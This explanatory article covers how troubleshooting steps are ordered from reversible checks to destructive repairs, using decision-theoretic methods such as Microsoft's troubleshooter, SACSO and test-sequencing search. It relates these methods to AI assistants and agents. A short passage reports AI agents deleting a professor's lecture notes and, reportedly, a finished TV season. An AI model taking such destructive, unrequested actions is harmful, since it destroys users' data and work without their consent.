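# How AI repair and diagnostic assistants order troubleshooting steps, from reversible checks to irreversible ones

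## What it means to order troubleshooting steps by destructiveness

Troubleshooting means looking for the cause of a fault in a device, a program or a body, and trying to remove it. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for the engineers who keep the company's services running, describes it as a loop of forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing it and repeating. At most points in the loop there are many possible next steps, and some of them can't be undone. People now often get their next step from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and can also operate other software. Whether such a model can learn to put low-risk, reversible steps ahead of destructive, irreversible ones depends partly on training. It also depends on what "reversible" and "destructive" mean, which engineers were working on long before language models existed.

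Suppose a Pixel owner tells an assistant that her phone's battery used to last all day but now runs out by early afternoon. The assistant tells her to do a factory reset, which returns the phone to its original state. This may well work. If an app is draining the battery, the reset will remove it, but it will also remove every other app on the phone.

Google's help page *Fix battery drain problem* puts the reset last. It begins with the phone's built-in battery diagnostics, then has the owner restrict, force-stop, and uninstall the apps that use the most power. A restart and software updates follow. The reset appears under "advanced steps", with a warning that it removes all data from the phone and advice to make a backup first. Google's *Get the most life from your Android device's battery*, written for Android phones in general, also leaves the reset until after the restart and the updates.

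The reset is a poor first step even when it would fix the phone, because a much less drastic step might have fixed it too. Checking which apps use the battery takes a minute; on an iPhone, the settings show up to ten days of usage, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Even if the reset works, the owner doesn't learn what caused the drain. She will probably reinstall the app responsible, and the drain will return. If the problem is a worn-out battery, she has erased her phone for very little benefit, and she may not find that out soon. Google notes that battery optimisation can take a few weeks to settle after a reset, so fast drain on the third day doesn't show whether the reset worked.

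### Checks, repair steps and three kinds of loss

A *check* is a step someone takes to gather information about a fault without trying to fix it. A *repair step* is meant to remove the fault, such as by replacing a part or reinstalling software. The two differ in purpose, since a repair step can also provide information. Starting a phone in safe mode, without the apps its owner has downloaded, is purely a check. Google's *Find problem apps by rebooting to safe mode* explains that if the trouble goes away in safe mode, an app is probably causing it. The phone isn't fixed, but the owner knows where to look. She then removes recently downloaded apps one at a time, restarting after each, so that every repair step also tests whether one app is the cause. Checks can have side effects too. Safe mode removes some widgets from the home screen, and Google suggests taking a screenshot beforehand to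 help put them back.

A step is *reversible* if the earlier state can be restored with little effort or expense, and *destructive* if it loses something that nobody can restore with reasonable effort or expense. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for software that operates graphical interfaces on a user's behalf, has a middle class of "compensatable" actions. For example, nobody can unsend a mistaken notification, but a cancellation message can follow it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists and also when compensation would take too much effort or expense. The boundary therefore depends more on how hard recovery is than on whether it is physically possible. The phone's owner could rebuild much of what the reset erased, given a free weekend and a perfect memory of the settings, but few people would call the reset reversible for that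 reason.

An *invasive* step opens or takes apart the system, whether or not it can be put back together. Invasive steps are easy to confuse with destructive ones, but a step can be one without being the other. Unscrewing the case of a desktop computer to see whether the fan turns is invasive but not destructive, because the case can be screwed back on. A factory reset is destructive because it erases the user's photographs, even though the device is never opened.

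A destructive step can destroy property or data, remove evidence of the fault, or rule out later options. The loss of property or data is the obvious one, such as losing photographs or a database, or snapping a part while prising it out.

Evidence is a less obvious thing to lose, because a step can destroy it while leaving everything the owner cares about intact. For some months, restarting an iPhone, normally about as harmless as a step can be, could erase signs of a break-in. iPhones keep a log of processes that delay shutdown, and investigators have used it to find traces of the commercial spyware Pegasus and Predator. *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update*, by the phone-security company iVerify, reported that iOS 26, released in September 2025, overwrote this log at each restart instead of adding to it. Anyone who installed the update and then restarted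 the phone unknowingly erased any older traces. *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* (Frielingsdorf, 2026) reports that Apple undid the change in iOS 26.2, and adds that the log mattered for spyware versions from before 2023, since newer ones leave no such traces. Failure analysts and forensic examiners make it a professional rule to avoid this kind of loss.

A step can also destroy a later option, which is something one could otherwise have done next. A technician who fits the last spare part in stock on a guess destroys no data or evidence, but if the guess is wrong, the machine that does need the part will have to wait. Resetting a phone can also remove an option. The owner must enter security information to restore data after a reset, so Google tells owners to make sure they know a Google Account on the phone before resetting it. An owner who finds out only after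 the reset that she has forgotten the password may be unable to get at data that is still safe on Google's servers.

### The same step in different circumstances

Whether a step is safe or destructive depends on the circumstances, so it is hard to label each step in a list as one or the other. The iPhone restart erased evidence under one version of the software but not under another. A factory reset is similarly less destructive with a tested backup than without one.

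In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of AI systems into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". They allow a claim of exact restoration only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acted can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A backup satisfies only the first condition. The forgotten password fails the second, and a private message sent to the wrong person fails the third even if the mailbox is backed up.

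Their experiments show that whether an action can be undone depends on details. They closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, then reopened it. The text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor came back in none of the three. In another test, they undid an edit to a file by restoring a saved copy of the whole file. This restored the original exactly, but where someone had since changed a different paragraph, it erased that change too, in all four test files. The phone's owner runs the same risk if she restores last month's backup, because she loses anything that has arrived since and isn't stored elsewhere. The tests show that an undo can itself be destructive, but they were small and used files made for the purpose, so they don't show how often undoing goes wrong in practice.

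In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude was given the task of renumbering pages for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. The files later turned up in Dropbox, an online storage service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That same autumn, an AI system with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished television season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, which relies on a Swedish newspaper's sources, says that the backup system had failed and the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. In both cases, the size of the loss depended on whether a working copy existed elsewhere,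 which is why it matters that a backup has been tested.

### Priced and strict ordering

There are two broad ways to turn all this into an order of steps.

*Priced ordering* weighs the possible loss from a step, along with the time and money it takes, against the chance that the step will work. A destructive step can then come early if it is likely enough to fix the fault and the loss is small enough. Microsoft's troubleshooter uses an exact version of this idea, based on a rule about probability and cost. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* gives a looser version, advising that the riskiness of a fix should grow with the severity of the outage.

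Weighing each step's likely losses, including time, against its chance of working lets an assistant adapt the order to the case. Suppose a phone is a week old and everything on it is also in the owner's account. A reset would take her perhaps an hour, while removing forty apps one by one, with a restart after each, could take the afternoon. Resetting early is sensible there, and this method allows it. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the losses and probabilities, usually before anyone understands the fault. An assistant cannot know that a phone holds the only recording of a dead parent's voice unless it asks. The probability estimates are sometimes wrong too. In the YouTube outage from which Google drew its advice, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load, and it did not fix the outage.

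*Strict ordering* puts every reversible step before any destructive one, regardless of the probabilities. It requires no estimate of what the photographs are worth, and a third party can check a record of the steps to see whether the model followed the rule. That is a considerable advantage when nobody has verified the model's judgement of probabilities. But taken literally, the rule never allows the reset, because there is always another setting to try. Waiting can also be destructive while the fault continues. A failing hard disk may lose more data during a long series of harmless-looking scans than it would have if someone had stopped scanning and replaced it.

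Strict ordering also needs an agreed line between reversible and destructive steps, which is hard to draw. When Sufi reviewed 148 software tools against the draft labels in the pair's own catalogue, Sufi's ratings matched the labels for 75 and were more severe for 67. This suggests that the definitions leave plenty of room for argument, but it does not measure how far independent experts would disagree, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed.

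In practice many organisations use an *escalation ladder*, a list of steps fixed in advance that runs from the mildest to the most drastic. Google's battery page is one example, though its ordering is not quite strict. It lists uninstalling apps, which can delete their data, before the restart, which carries almost no risk.

### Advisers and agents

How much a bad order matters depends on who carries out the steps. An *adviser* is a model that only tells a person what to do, while an *agent* carries out steps itself through tools, which are programs it can call to do things like delete a file or restart a server. If an adviser suggests a reset, the phone's owner can decline or ask whether there is something else to try first. This protection is limited, since she asked for help because she didn't know what to do, but it gives her time to think of the photographs she could lose. An agent that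 picks the destructive step first may not allow that time. But an agent can often run a dozen checks in the time a person needs to find the right menu, so saving time is less of a reason to skip them.

Developers can give the user a chance to stop a destructive step by making the agent ask first. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or, if it changes things, as destructive or additive. An application can then let the agent read freely but show the user a list of files before the agent deletes any. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest supplier can label a file-deleting tool as read-only.

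Asking for confirmation also interrupts routine work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing ordinary, harmless work and found that a simple rule separating reading from writing would have triggered 1,895 confirmation requests. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to regard such requests as friction and prefer to confine the agent to a sealed-off environment. An agent that ordered its steps sensibly would have less need for confirmations or isolation.

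### How a model acquires an order, and how anyone can tell

A language model first learns by imitation. Training adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a large collection of text, and developers usually continue with a smaller set of example answers of the kind they want. The model tends to reproduce the order of steps in its examples, so it tends to put the reset last if it learned from manufacturers' help pages, but may put it first if it learned from forum posts by frustrated users.

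Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, and a person, a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the model can learn an ideal sequence of steps that no example contained. But if the score depends only on whether the battery drain stops, an immediate factory reset gets the same full score as an hour of patient checking that ends in the removal of one app.

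An *evaluation* tests a model on a set of tasks and scores the results by a fixed rule, without changing the model. Developers try to keep the tasks out of the training data so that a good score reflects ability rather than memory. The tasks may be written questions, conversations with a simulated customer, or work on a simulated computer that the model can damage without consequences. Like the score in training, an evaluation that records only the final state of the phone can't detect whether the steps were taken in a bad order. To detect that, it has to examine the sequence of steps or deduct points for each one.

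## Microsoft's troubleshooter: ordering repairs by probability and cost

An evaluator who deducts points for each step has to decide what each step costs and how much cost a given chance of success is worth. Three Microsoft researchers worked on both questions in the mid-1990s. *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1994) sets out a method and applies it to printing problems, photocopier feeders, cars that won't start and gas turbines.

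*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (1995), an article for a wider readership, opens with an office worker whose finished report won't print. Earlier diagnostic programs concentrated on identifying the fault, but she wants her report on paper. The researchers therefore aimed to get the device working at the lowest expected cost, so a check is worth making only if it lowers the expected cost of the whole repair.

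The troubleshooter stores a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In the car version, the battery's age affects its power, and its power affects the lights, the radio and the starter. If the driver reports that the headlights work, the program recalculates how likely each fault is and recommends a next step. It doesn't plan the whole repair in advance because the number of possible plans grows too fast. With five components and three possible observations, the tree of possibilities has nearly 340,000 endpoints.

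### Expected cost and the swap argument

Suppose a technician tries repairs blind, without first checking whether each part is at fault. Step 1 costs C₁ and has a chance p₁ of fixing the device, step 2 costs C₂ with chance p₂, and so on. She always pays for step 1, but she pays for step 2 only if step 1 fails, and for step 3 only if both have failed. The *expected cost of repair* is therefore

C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)C₃ + …

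The costs can be in minutes or in money, as long as every step uses the same unit.

To find the cheapest order, take any two neighbouring steps, A and B, and swap them. Let q be the chance that the device is still broken when the technician reaches the pair. Doing A and then B adds qC_A + (q − p_A)C_B to the expected cost. Doing B and then A adds qC_B + (q − p_B)C_A. The swap doesn't affect earlier steps, and it doesn't affect later ones either, because the technician reaches those only if A and B have both failed. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that A should go first exactly when

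p_A / C_A > p_B / C_B.

If any neighbouring pair breaks this condition, swapping it makes the list cheaper. The cheapest list therefore runs from the highest *probability-to-cost ratio* to the lowest. Finding the best order for ten steps takes ten divisions and a sort, even though there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the device has exactly one fault and that each step can fix only its own fault. When one step fails, each remaining step's probability of working therefore rises by the same factor. The result also depends on a step costing the same wherever it comes in the list, and on the technician learning only whether the device now works after each step.

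Heckerman and colleagues also allow for a service call, which has a fixed price and always works. The program recommends it once 1 divided by its price is higher than the ratio of every remaining step. For a mechanic repairing a jet on the runway, the service call might mean replacing the whole engine and sending the faulty one to a workshop. A drastic step can therefore come early when milder ones are slow and unlikely to work.

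### A crashing laptop

In an invented example, a laptop keeps crashing and its owner can choose from three blind repairs. Unplugging a peripheral takes 3 minutes and has a 0.15 chance of stopping the crashes. Swapping the memory module takes 25 minutes and has a 0.25 chance. Erasing the disk and reinstalling the system takes 40 minutes and has a 0.60 chance.

If only time counts, the ratios are 0.05 for unplugging, 0.015 for reinstalling and 0.01 for the memory swap, so reinstalling comes second. The expected time is 3 + 0.85 × 40 + 0.25 × 25, or 43.25 minutes. Leaving the reinstall until last raises it to 48.25 minutes.

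Now suppose the disk holds files without a backup, with a one-in-ten chance that they include something the owner would spend 3,000 minutes to get back. The expected loss is 300 minutes, which raises the reinstall's expected time from 40 minutes to 340. Its ratio falls below 0.002, so the reinstall should come last.

| What the owner counts | Reinstall second | Reinstall last |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 43.25 | 48.25 |
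| Time and an expected data loss of 300 minutes | 298.25 | 228.25 |
| Time, with a 15-minute backup before reinstalling | 56.0 | 57.25 |

The order switches well before 300 minutes. The reinstall's ratio drops below the memory swap's once its expected loss exceeds 20 minutes, bringing its total cost above 60.

A backup can move the reinstall back to second place. If copying the files takes 15 minutes and prevents the loss entirely, the reinstall takes 55 minutes, including the backup. The owner should make the backup just before reinstalling, so that she spends the 15 minutes only if unplugging the peripheral has failed. If the backup took more than 20 minutes, the reinstall would go back to last place.

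### Looking before repairing

The laptop's owner repaired blind. Often she could check a part first and repair it only if it turned out to be faulty. Breese and Heckerman (1996), in a paper also called *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, give the formula for this case. Each part i now has two costs, Cᵢᵒ for observing it and Cᵢʳ for repairing it. The technician pays for the observation if she gets that far down the list, and pays for the repair only if the part is the faulty one. The expected cost is the sum, over all the parts, of

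(chance that the fault is still unfound) × Cᵢᵒ + pᵢ × Cᵢʳ.

The second term doesn't depend on where the part comes in the list, because the technician always repairs only the faulty part. When two neighbouring parts swap places, the repair costs cancel out, so the best order follows pᵢ / Cᵢᵒ, the chance that the part is at fault divided by the cost of inspecting it.

Destructiveness therefore changes the order only for steps that someone takes without first confirming the fault. Suppose a 20-minute scan can show whether the laptop's installed system is at fault. Its ratio is 0.60 / 20, or 0.03, so it goes before the memory swap regardless of what is on the disk. The owner erases the disk only if the scan shows that the system is at fault.

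The 1994 method kept the repair's cost in the ratio, as an approximation for devices that might have several faults. With a 300-minute data loss, it would put the scan after the memory swap. If there is only one fault, this order raises the expected cost from 230.25 to 240.25 minutes without preventing any data loss.

But 230.25 minutes is still slightly more than the 228.25 the owner would expect to spend if she skipped the scan and left the reinstall until last. If there is only one fault and every other repair has failed, the system must be to blame, so she would learn nothing new from a scan at that point. Elimination also works as a check, but only if the list of possible faults is complete. The cancellation likewise requires a conclusive check, because a memory test that misses intermittent faults would leave some chance of erasing the disk unnecessarily.

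### Results for cars and printers

Heckerman and colleagues tested their planner on 1,000 simulated faults in cars that wouldn't start. Following its plans cost an average of $154 per car, compared with $457 for repairing parts in random order. A fixed order that put the parts that were cheapest to inspect first, with ties broken by repair cost, averaged $298. If the fault had been known in advance, the average would have been $127.

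The fixed order, the experiment's closest equivalent to an escalation ladder that ignores probability, cost almost twice as much as the planner. But the comparison favors the planner in two ways. The planner used the same network that generated the faults, so its probabilities were exactly right. It could also make checks, while the fixed order consisted only of repairs, so we can't tell how much of the $144 gap came from better ordering.

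The printer work added a new kind of check, in which the user changes a setting, sees what happens and changes it back. Breese and Heckerman use the example of a computer that can't print over a network. Going straight to repairs, starting with whether the network printer is switched on and online, is expected to take 13.62 minutes. The user can instead connect to a local printer first. If the page prints, which has a probability of 0.42, the computer is probably fine and the remaining repair is expected to take 7.07 minutes. If it doesn't, the remaining repair is expected to take 13.83 minutes. The weighted average is 10.98 minutes, and switching the setting and restoring it adds 2, for a total of 12.98, slightly less than going straight to repairs.

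This method counts the time needed to undo a check as part of the time the check takes. A reversible step therefore goes first because it narrows down the fault quickly, not because it is reversible. In simulation, allowing reversible checks reduced the average repair time from 14.4 minutes to 13.4. Microsoft shipped the printing troubleshooter in a support kit for Windows 95, but without this feature.

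### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule assumes that checking whether a step worked costs nothing, as the 1995 article explicitly states. This assumption is badly wrong for a laptop that crashes a few times a day. If the owner has to wait an hour after each step to see whether the crashes have stopped, that hour is added to the time for every step. Counting only time, the rule then puts the reinstall first and unplugging the peripheral last. A wait of just over nine minutes is enough to put the reinstall ahead of the unplugging. The longer the wait, the more the rule favours the step most likely to work, which may well be the destructive one.

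One way around this is to do several steps before testing, an approach Ottosen and Jensen (2010) study in *When to Test?*. The laptop's owner could unplug the peripheral and swap the memory, then wait once to see whether the crashes stop. If they do, she won't know which step worked, but both are reversible, so she can put the old module back and find out.

A second weakness is that the rule treats steps as independent, but a reset removes many faults at once, including some that milder steps would also remove. Suppose that 0.20 of the reinstall's 0.60 chance comes from a faulty driver, a small program that operates one piece of hardware, and that the owner can restore the driver's previous version in 10 minutes. Restoring it has a ratio of 0.02, so the rule puts it ahead of the reinstall. If only time counts, this is a mistake. The expected repair time is 43.75 minutes with the driver step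 and 43.25 without it, because the reinstall replaces the driver anyway.

The driver step matters much more when the owner has data to lose. If that step fails, the reinstall's share of the original probability drops from 0.60 to 0.40. The best plan is to try the driver and the memory before reinstalling once the expected data loss exceeds about one minute, compared with 20 minutes without the driver step. Mild steps that fix some of the same faults as a reset greatly weaken the case for resetting early, and an assistant that leaves them off its list will reset too soon even if its arithmetic is correct.

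As with the phone's battery drain, the reset hides the cause, so the owner may install the faulty driver again next week. The formula covers only the time until the laptop works, so it counts the reset as a complete success. Adding the expected cost of a repeat failure to the cost of the reset would correct for this, but it requires another estimate. Microsoft's program accounts for part of the problem by discarding, after each repair, any earlier observation that the repair could have changed. After a full reinstall, that would be most of what the owner had noticed about the software.

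Dependent steps also make the best order hard to compute. Ottosen and Jensen note that "basically all non-trivial troubleshooting domains are NP-hard", so no known method reliably finds the best order quickly when the list of steps is long. A similar problem arises when the time or money a step takes depends on the order. For example, a memory swap takes less time once the case is open.

### SACSO: questions for people who can't fix printers

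The Microsoft method assumed that a repair works if it addresses the right part. SACSO (Systems for Automated Customer Support Operations), a collaboration between Aalborg University in Denmark and Hewlett-Packard, dropped that assumption. *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems* (Langseth and Jensen, 2003) describes the web-based troubleshooter that the project produced for printer users with no training.

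An untrained user may install a new network card incorrectly without noticing. The SACSO model therefore multiplies the chance that a part is at fault by the chance that the user repairs it properly. If one in five owners would install the laptop's new memory module incorrectly, the chance that replacing it fixes the problem falls from 0.25 to 0.20. A failed repair also no longer rules out the part, since the user may have made a mistake.

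Many printer repairs overlap. Reseating a toner cartridge and replacing it can both cure a badly seated cartridge, so if one fails, the chance that the other will work changes. Switching the printer off and on clears many temporary problems at once, and if it doesn't help, the user has ruled all of them out. Langseth and Jensen reduce a step's cost by the expected value of what its failure would reveal, so a restart can come earlier than its chance of success alone would justify.

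They also measured how far the simple ratio rule falls short when steps overlap, using three small models with randomly varied costs and probabilities. They recalculated the ratios after each failed step and compared the resulting order with one found by a slower search. The rule did worse in 4 to 9 per cent of runs, usually by 4 or 5 per cent and never by more than 9.2 per cent. The difficulty of finding the perfect order therefore matters little in practice, at least on problems of this size.

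Questions made a far bigger difference to the expected cost. The SACSO troubleshooter can run checks by asking about symptoms, such as whether a test page prints correctly, and about the setup, such as which operating system the computer runs. On nine of the project's printer models, repair sequences without questions cost an average of 59 per cent more than the best possible strategy. Well-timed questions cut the excess to 2.5 per cent. In one model with 13 repairs and four questions, the expected cost fell from 300.85 to 125.56.

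Breese and Heckerman's program had compared asking a question now with never asking it. This overstates the question's value because it ignores the option of trying the most promising repair first and asking only if that fails. With this comparison, the average excess was 21.5 per cent. In a model with nine repairs and three questions, it led to a cost of 205.54, against 155.10 with no questions. Putting every harmless check first can therefore cost more than making no checks, even though each one is cheap.

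### Pricing what nobody can replace

Langseth and Jensen mention in a footnote that the SACSO developers also raised the cost of an action partly to reflect the danger of causing new faults. That seems reasonable for a bent connector, because its repair has a price. The owner of the crashing laptop might object that the same method can't work for losing the only photographs of her late father. She can't say how many minutes they are worth, and any figure the assistant chose would be made up.

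Someone who favors assigning a value to lost data can answer that strict ordering does so too, but implicitly. In the laptop example, always leaving the reinstall until last amounts to valuing the data at more than 20 minutes. If there were also a reversible step that took ten hours and had a one-in-a-hundred chance of working, strict ordering would still put it before the reinstall. That makes sense only if the expected loss is worth about 600 hours, yet the photographs are the same in both cases. And if the rule lets the owner erase the disk once the list runs out, it implies that the photographs are worth less than a working laptop.

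This reply is correct about the arithmetic, but the owner doesn't have to know what the photographs are worth, only whether losing them would be worse than spending another 20 minutes. She can answer that at once. Any figure above 20 minutes, even an infinite one, produces the same order. A made-up figure does no harm when it is far from the point where the order changes, so the objection to assigning one is weaker than it first appears.

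The more dangerous mistake is to treat the files on the disk as worth nothing, which an assistant may do if it doesn't ask what is there. In the example, there was a one-in-ten chance of valuable files. If the assistant first spends a minute asking about them, the owner can skip the backup in nine cases out of ten, and the expected total is about 45.5 minutes, compared with 56.0 if the owner always makes the backup.

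Weighting losses by their probability has a more serious problem with rare disasters. The formula treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 3,000 minutes of work as equal to a certain loss of 300, but many people don't. Someone who would happily sacrifice an afternoon's work may refuse even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing those photographs, and an average over thousands of customers would hide her preference. A strict rule protects her whatever the assistant estimates. It is reasonable to weight ordinary losses by probability but require a tested backup, or the owner's explicit consent, before risking anything she calls irreplaceable. If no backup is possible and only the reinstall remains, no ordering rule can settle the matter, and she has to choose between the laptop and the photographs.

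### Repairs proposed by language models

Some current systems consider probability but not cost. *RESKILL* (2026) describes a method for repairing a language-model agent's skills, the reusable instructions it follows, after it fails a task. The model lists possible explanations for the failure, gives each a weight and proposes patches. The system tries the patch that addresses the explanations with the most combined weight, retests the task and revises the explanations if the task fails again. The Microsoft rule gives much the same order when costs are equal, so ignoring cost is sensible when every patch takes about as long to test and is easy to remove, but it would be a poor way to order a list of repairs that includes erasing a disk.

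*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) applies the full expected-cost reasoning to repairs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hwang and Won simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that accept some combinations of settings and reject others. A controller started with a wrong rule for each stage. The model received six test results per stage and proposed a corrected rule, which was exactly right for 16 of the 48 stages. The controller could then try a combination, pay for a test, or take a guaranteed backup at a fixed price, the equivalent of Microsoft's service call.

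Costs fell by 2.14 per cent when the controller, instead of trusting the model's proposal completely, gave it half the weight and shared the rest among all the rules that fitted the results. Adding low-cost tests reduced costs by a further 7.83 per cent, but this saving almost vanished when each test cost four times as much. When Hwang and Won also counted the cost of resetting the device and setting it up, the controller ran no tests at all on one-off jobs. The researchers supplied every cost, and no step could destroy anything, so the experiment does not show whether a model could itself estimate the loss from a destructive step.

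Over a run of 64 jobs per device, testing became worthwhile again and cut costs by 5.07 per cent. A controller that gave the model's proposal no extra weight, and learned only from its ordinary work, had slightly lower costs still without running any tests. That difference is small enough to be due to chance in which 24 devices were used. Relying on the model's guess had a clearer effect. When neither controller ran tests, the one that favoured the guess had costs nearly 7 per cent higher than the one that treated every rule consistent with the results as equally likely. It used the backup more often, so it produced fewer results that could have proved the guess wrong.

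## Test sequencing in electronics and truck workshops

Microsoft's researchers built their troubleshooter around repairs and added checks where they lowered the total cost. Engineers who maintain aircraft and electronic equipment usually start with the checks. *Multiple Fault Isolation in Redundant Systems*, a 1997 report to NASA by Pattipati, Patterson-Hine and Iverson, mentions a model of the Black Hawk helicopter's movable tailplane with 238 possible sources of failure and 834 tests. A technician can't replace 238 parts one by one until the tailplane works, so she has to find the fault first. The *test sequencing problem* is to choose each test in turn so that she finds the fault at the lowest expected cost.

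To set up the problem, an engineer lists the possible faults, estimates the probability of each, assigns every test a cost, and fills in a table of which tests detect which faults. The solution is a *decision tree*, a plan that starts with one test and gives the next test for each possible result until only one explanation is left. To get the tree's expected cost, she adds up the costs of the tests leading to each fault, multiplies each total by that fault's probability, and sums the results.

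Pattipati and colleagues work through a small system with five possible faults and five tests, each costing 1. In their table, a 1 means the test detects the fault.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Fault 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Fault 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Fault 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
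| Fault 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Fault 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

The tree that needs the fewest tests on average starts with test 2 and then test 4. If both pass, nothing is wrong. If both fail, the problem is fault 5. If one passes and the other fails, two faults remain possible, and a third test distinguishes them. The technician stops after two tests 82 per cent of the time and after three otherwise, so the average is 2.18 tests.

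Finding the cheapest tree quickly gets harder as the number of tests grows. If every branch uses every test, there are about 1.66 million ways to arrange five pass/fail tests in a tree and more than 16 trillion ways to arrange six. Pattipati and Alexandridis (1990), in *Application of heuristic search and information theory to sequential fault diagnosis*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so large cases raise the same difficulty as ordering dependent repairs. The standard exact method, dynamic programming, works out the best continuation for every combination of results. Each test may have passed, failed or not been run, so each added test can triple the work.

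### Information per unit of cost

A much faster approach is to look only one step ahead and choose the test that gives the most information per unit of cost. Pattipati and colleagues credit this rule to R. A. Johnson, writing in 1960. Information is measured in *bits*. A test that splits the remaining possibilities into two equally likely halves gives one bit, and a test with a more predictable result gives less. If the chance of a fail is p, the test gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

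In an invented example, a dead amplifier has four parts, A, B, C and D, that are equally likely to have failed. One electrical test detects a fault in A, another detects a fault in C, and each costs 1. A teardown costs 3 and shows whether the fault is in the front half (A or B) or the back half (C or D).

The teardown splits the four possibilities two against two and gives 1 bit of information, while the test of A splits them one against three and gives 0.811 bits. But per unit of cost, the test of A gives 0.811 bits and the teardown only 0.333, so the test of A goes first, though the test of C ties with it. If A is healthy, the test of C and the teardown would each give 0.918 bits, so the test of C goes next because it costs less. The technician opens the amplifier only if C is healthy too, to tell B from D.

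The expected time is 1 + ¾ × 1 + ½ × 3, or 3.25 units. Starting with the teardown would take 4, since she would always need one more test. Leaving the teardown until last also means she opens the amplifier in only half of cases. The rule puts the teardown last only because it is slow. If opening the case took less than about 1.23 units, the rule would put the teardown first.

Simpson and Sheppard (1993), in *Fault Isolation in an Integrated Diagnostic Environment*, compared a similar information-based rule with simpler methods on a model of an antitank missile launcher. Tracing the signal back from the output took an average of 6.1 tests, and the information-based rule took 4.0. Testing near the middle of whatever remained took 4.2, so it achieved most of the saving without calculating information.

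Pattipati and Alexandridis showed that choosing each test by looking one step ahead gives the best test tree under certain conditions, such as equal test costs and equally likely faults, according to Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2010) in *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis*. Feldman and colleagues warn that the tree can be arbitrarily far from the best when costs differ.

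Suppose instead that opening the amplifier's case shows the technician which of the four parts has burnt out. The teardown now gives two bits at a cost of 3, or 0.667 bits per unit of cost, which is still less than the 0.811 for the electrical tests. The rule therefore still starts with the electrical tests, at an expected cost of 3.25, although opening the case straight away would cost exactly 3. An owner who wants the amplifier kept closed might prefer this mistake, but the rule doesn't ensure that its mistakes will favour the gentler test.

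### AO* search

Pattipati and Alexandridis wanted to find the cheapest tree without building all the others. They used AO*, a search method for problems in which a planner chooses the actions but not their results. At each point the planner needs only one good test, but it must plan what to do after each possible result.

AO* starts with the possible first tests and makes an optimistic estimate of the cost of everything that would follow each one. It then extends the plan with the lowest estimated total cost. As it fills in the details, it replaces estimates with better figures, and it switches plans if another one now has a lower total. It stops when the plan with the lowest total is complete. If no estimate was higher than the true cost, this plan is the best one, because every rejected plan would cost at least its estimate, and that estimate was already at least as high as the chosen plan's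 cost.

Pattipati and Alexandridis took their estimates from coding theory. A string of passes and fails that identifies a fault works like a codeword for it. Huffman coding, which compresses data by giving common symbols short codewords, produces the shortest possible average codeword, so no tree of pass/fail tests can average fewer tests than that codeword has bits. *Entropy*, the average number of bits needed to identify the fault, is slightly lower and easier to compute. For the five-fault system above, the Huffman figure is 1.59 tests and the entropy is 1.45. The best real tree needs 2.18, partly because no test in the table can show whether anything is wrong at all, which would be the most useful thing to learn first.

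Warnquist and Nyberg, in *A Heuristic for Near-Optimal Troubleshooting Using AO*, give a version of the estimate for tests with different costs. It assumes that each test supplies a full bit and that the technician can use the cheapest tests first. Applied to the original amplifier, it works like this:

- After a teardown, one bit is still missing, and the cheapest useful test costs 1. Starting with the teardown therefore costs at least 3 + 1 = 4.
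- After a test of A, there is a ¾ chance that B, C and D remain, with 1.585 bits missing. The test of C supplies the first bit for 1, and the other 0.585 must come from the teardown at 3 per bit, which makes about 2.75. Starting with A therefore costs at least 1 + ¾ × 2.75, or about 3.07.

AO* extends the plans that start with A and with C and calculates a full cost of 3.25 for each. Because this is below 4, it never needs to compute what would follow the teardown.

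### Ways to express destructiveness

Both methods treat a three-hour test the same as one that ruins a part worth three hours' pay. Engineers later added several features that could help distinguish the two, though they added them for other practical reasons.

Raghavan, Shakeri and Pattipati (1999), in *Optimal and near-optimal test sequencing algorithms with realistic test models*, allow precedence constraints, which require one test to come before another. An engineer could use them to require both electrical tests before anyone opens the amplifier. Constraining every pair of reversible and destructive tests would give her strict ordering, but she can also constrain only the pairs that matter.

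They also allow *setup operations*, which a technician performs once before a group of tests. If removing the case accounts for 2 of the teardown's 3 units, a second test inside the amplifier adds only the time for the test itself. A backup works the same way because one copy protects the files through every later step.

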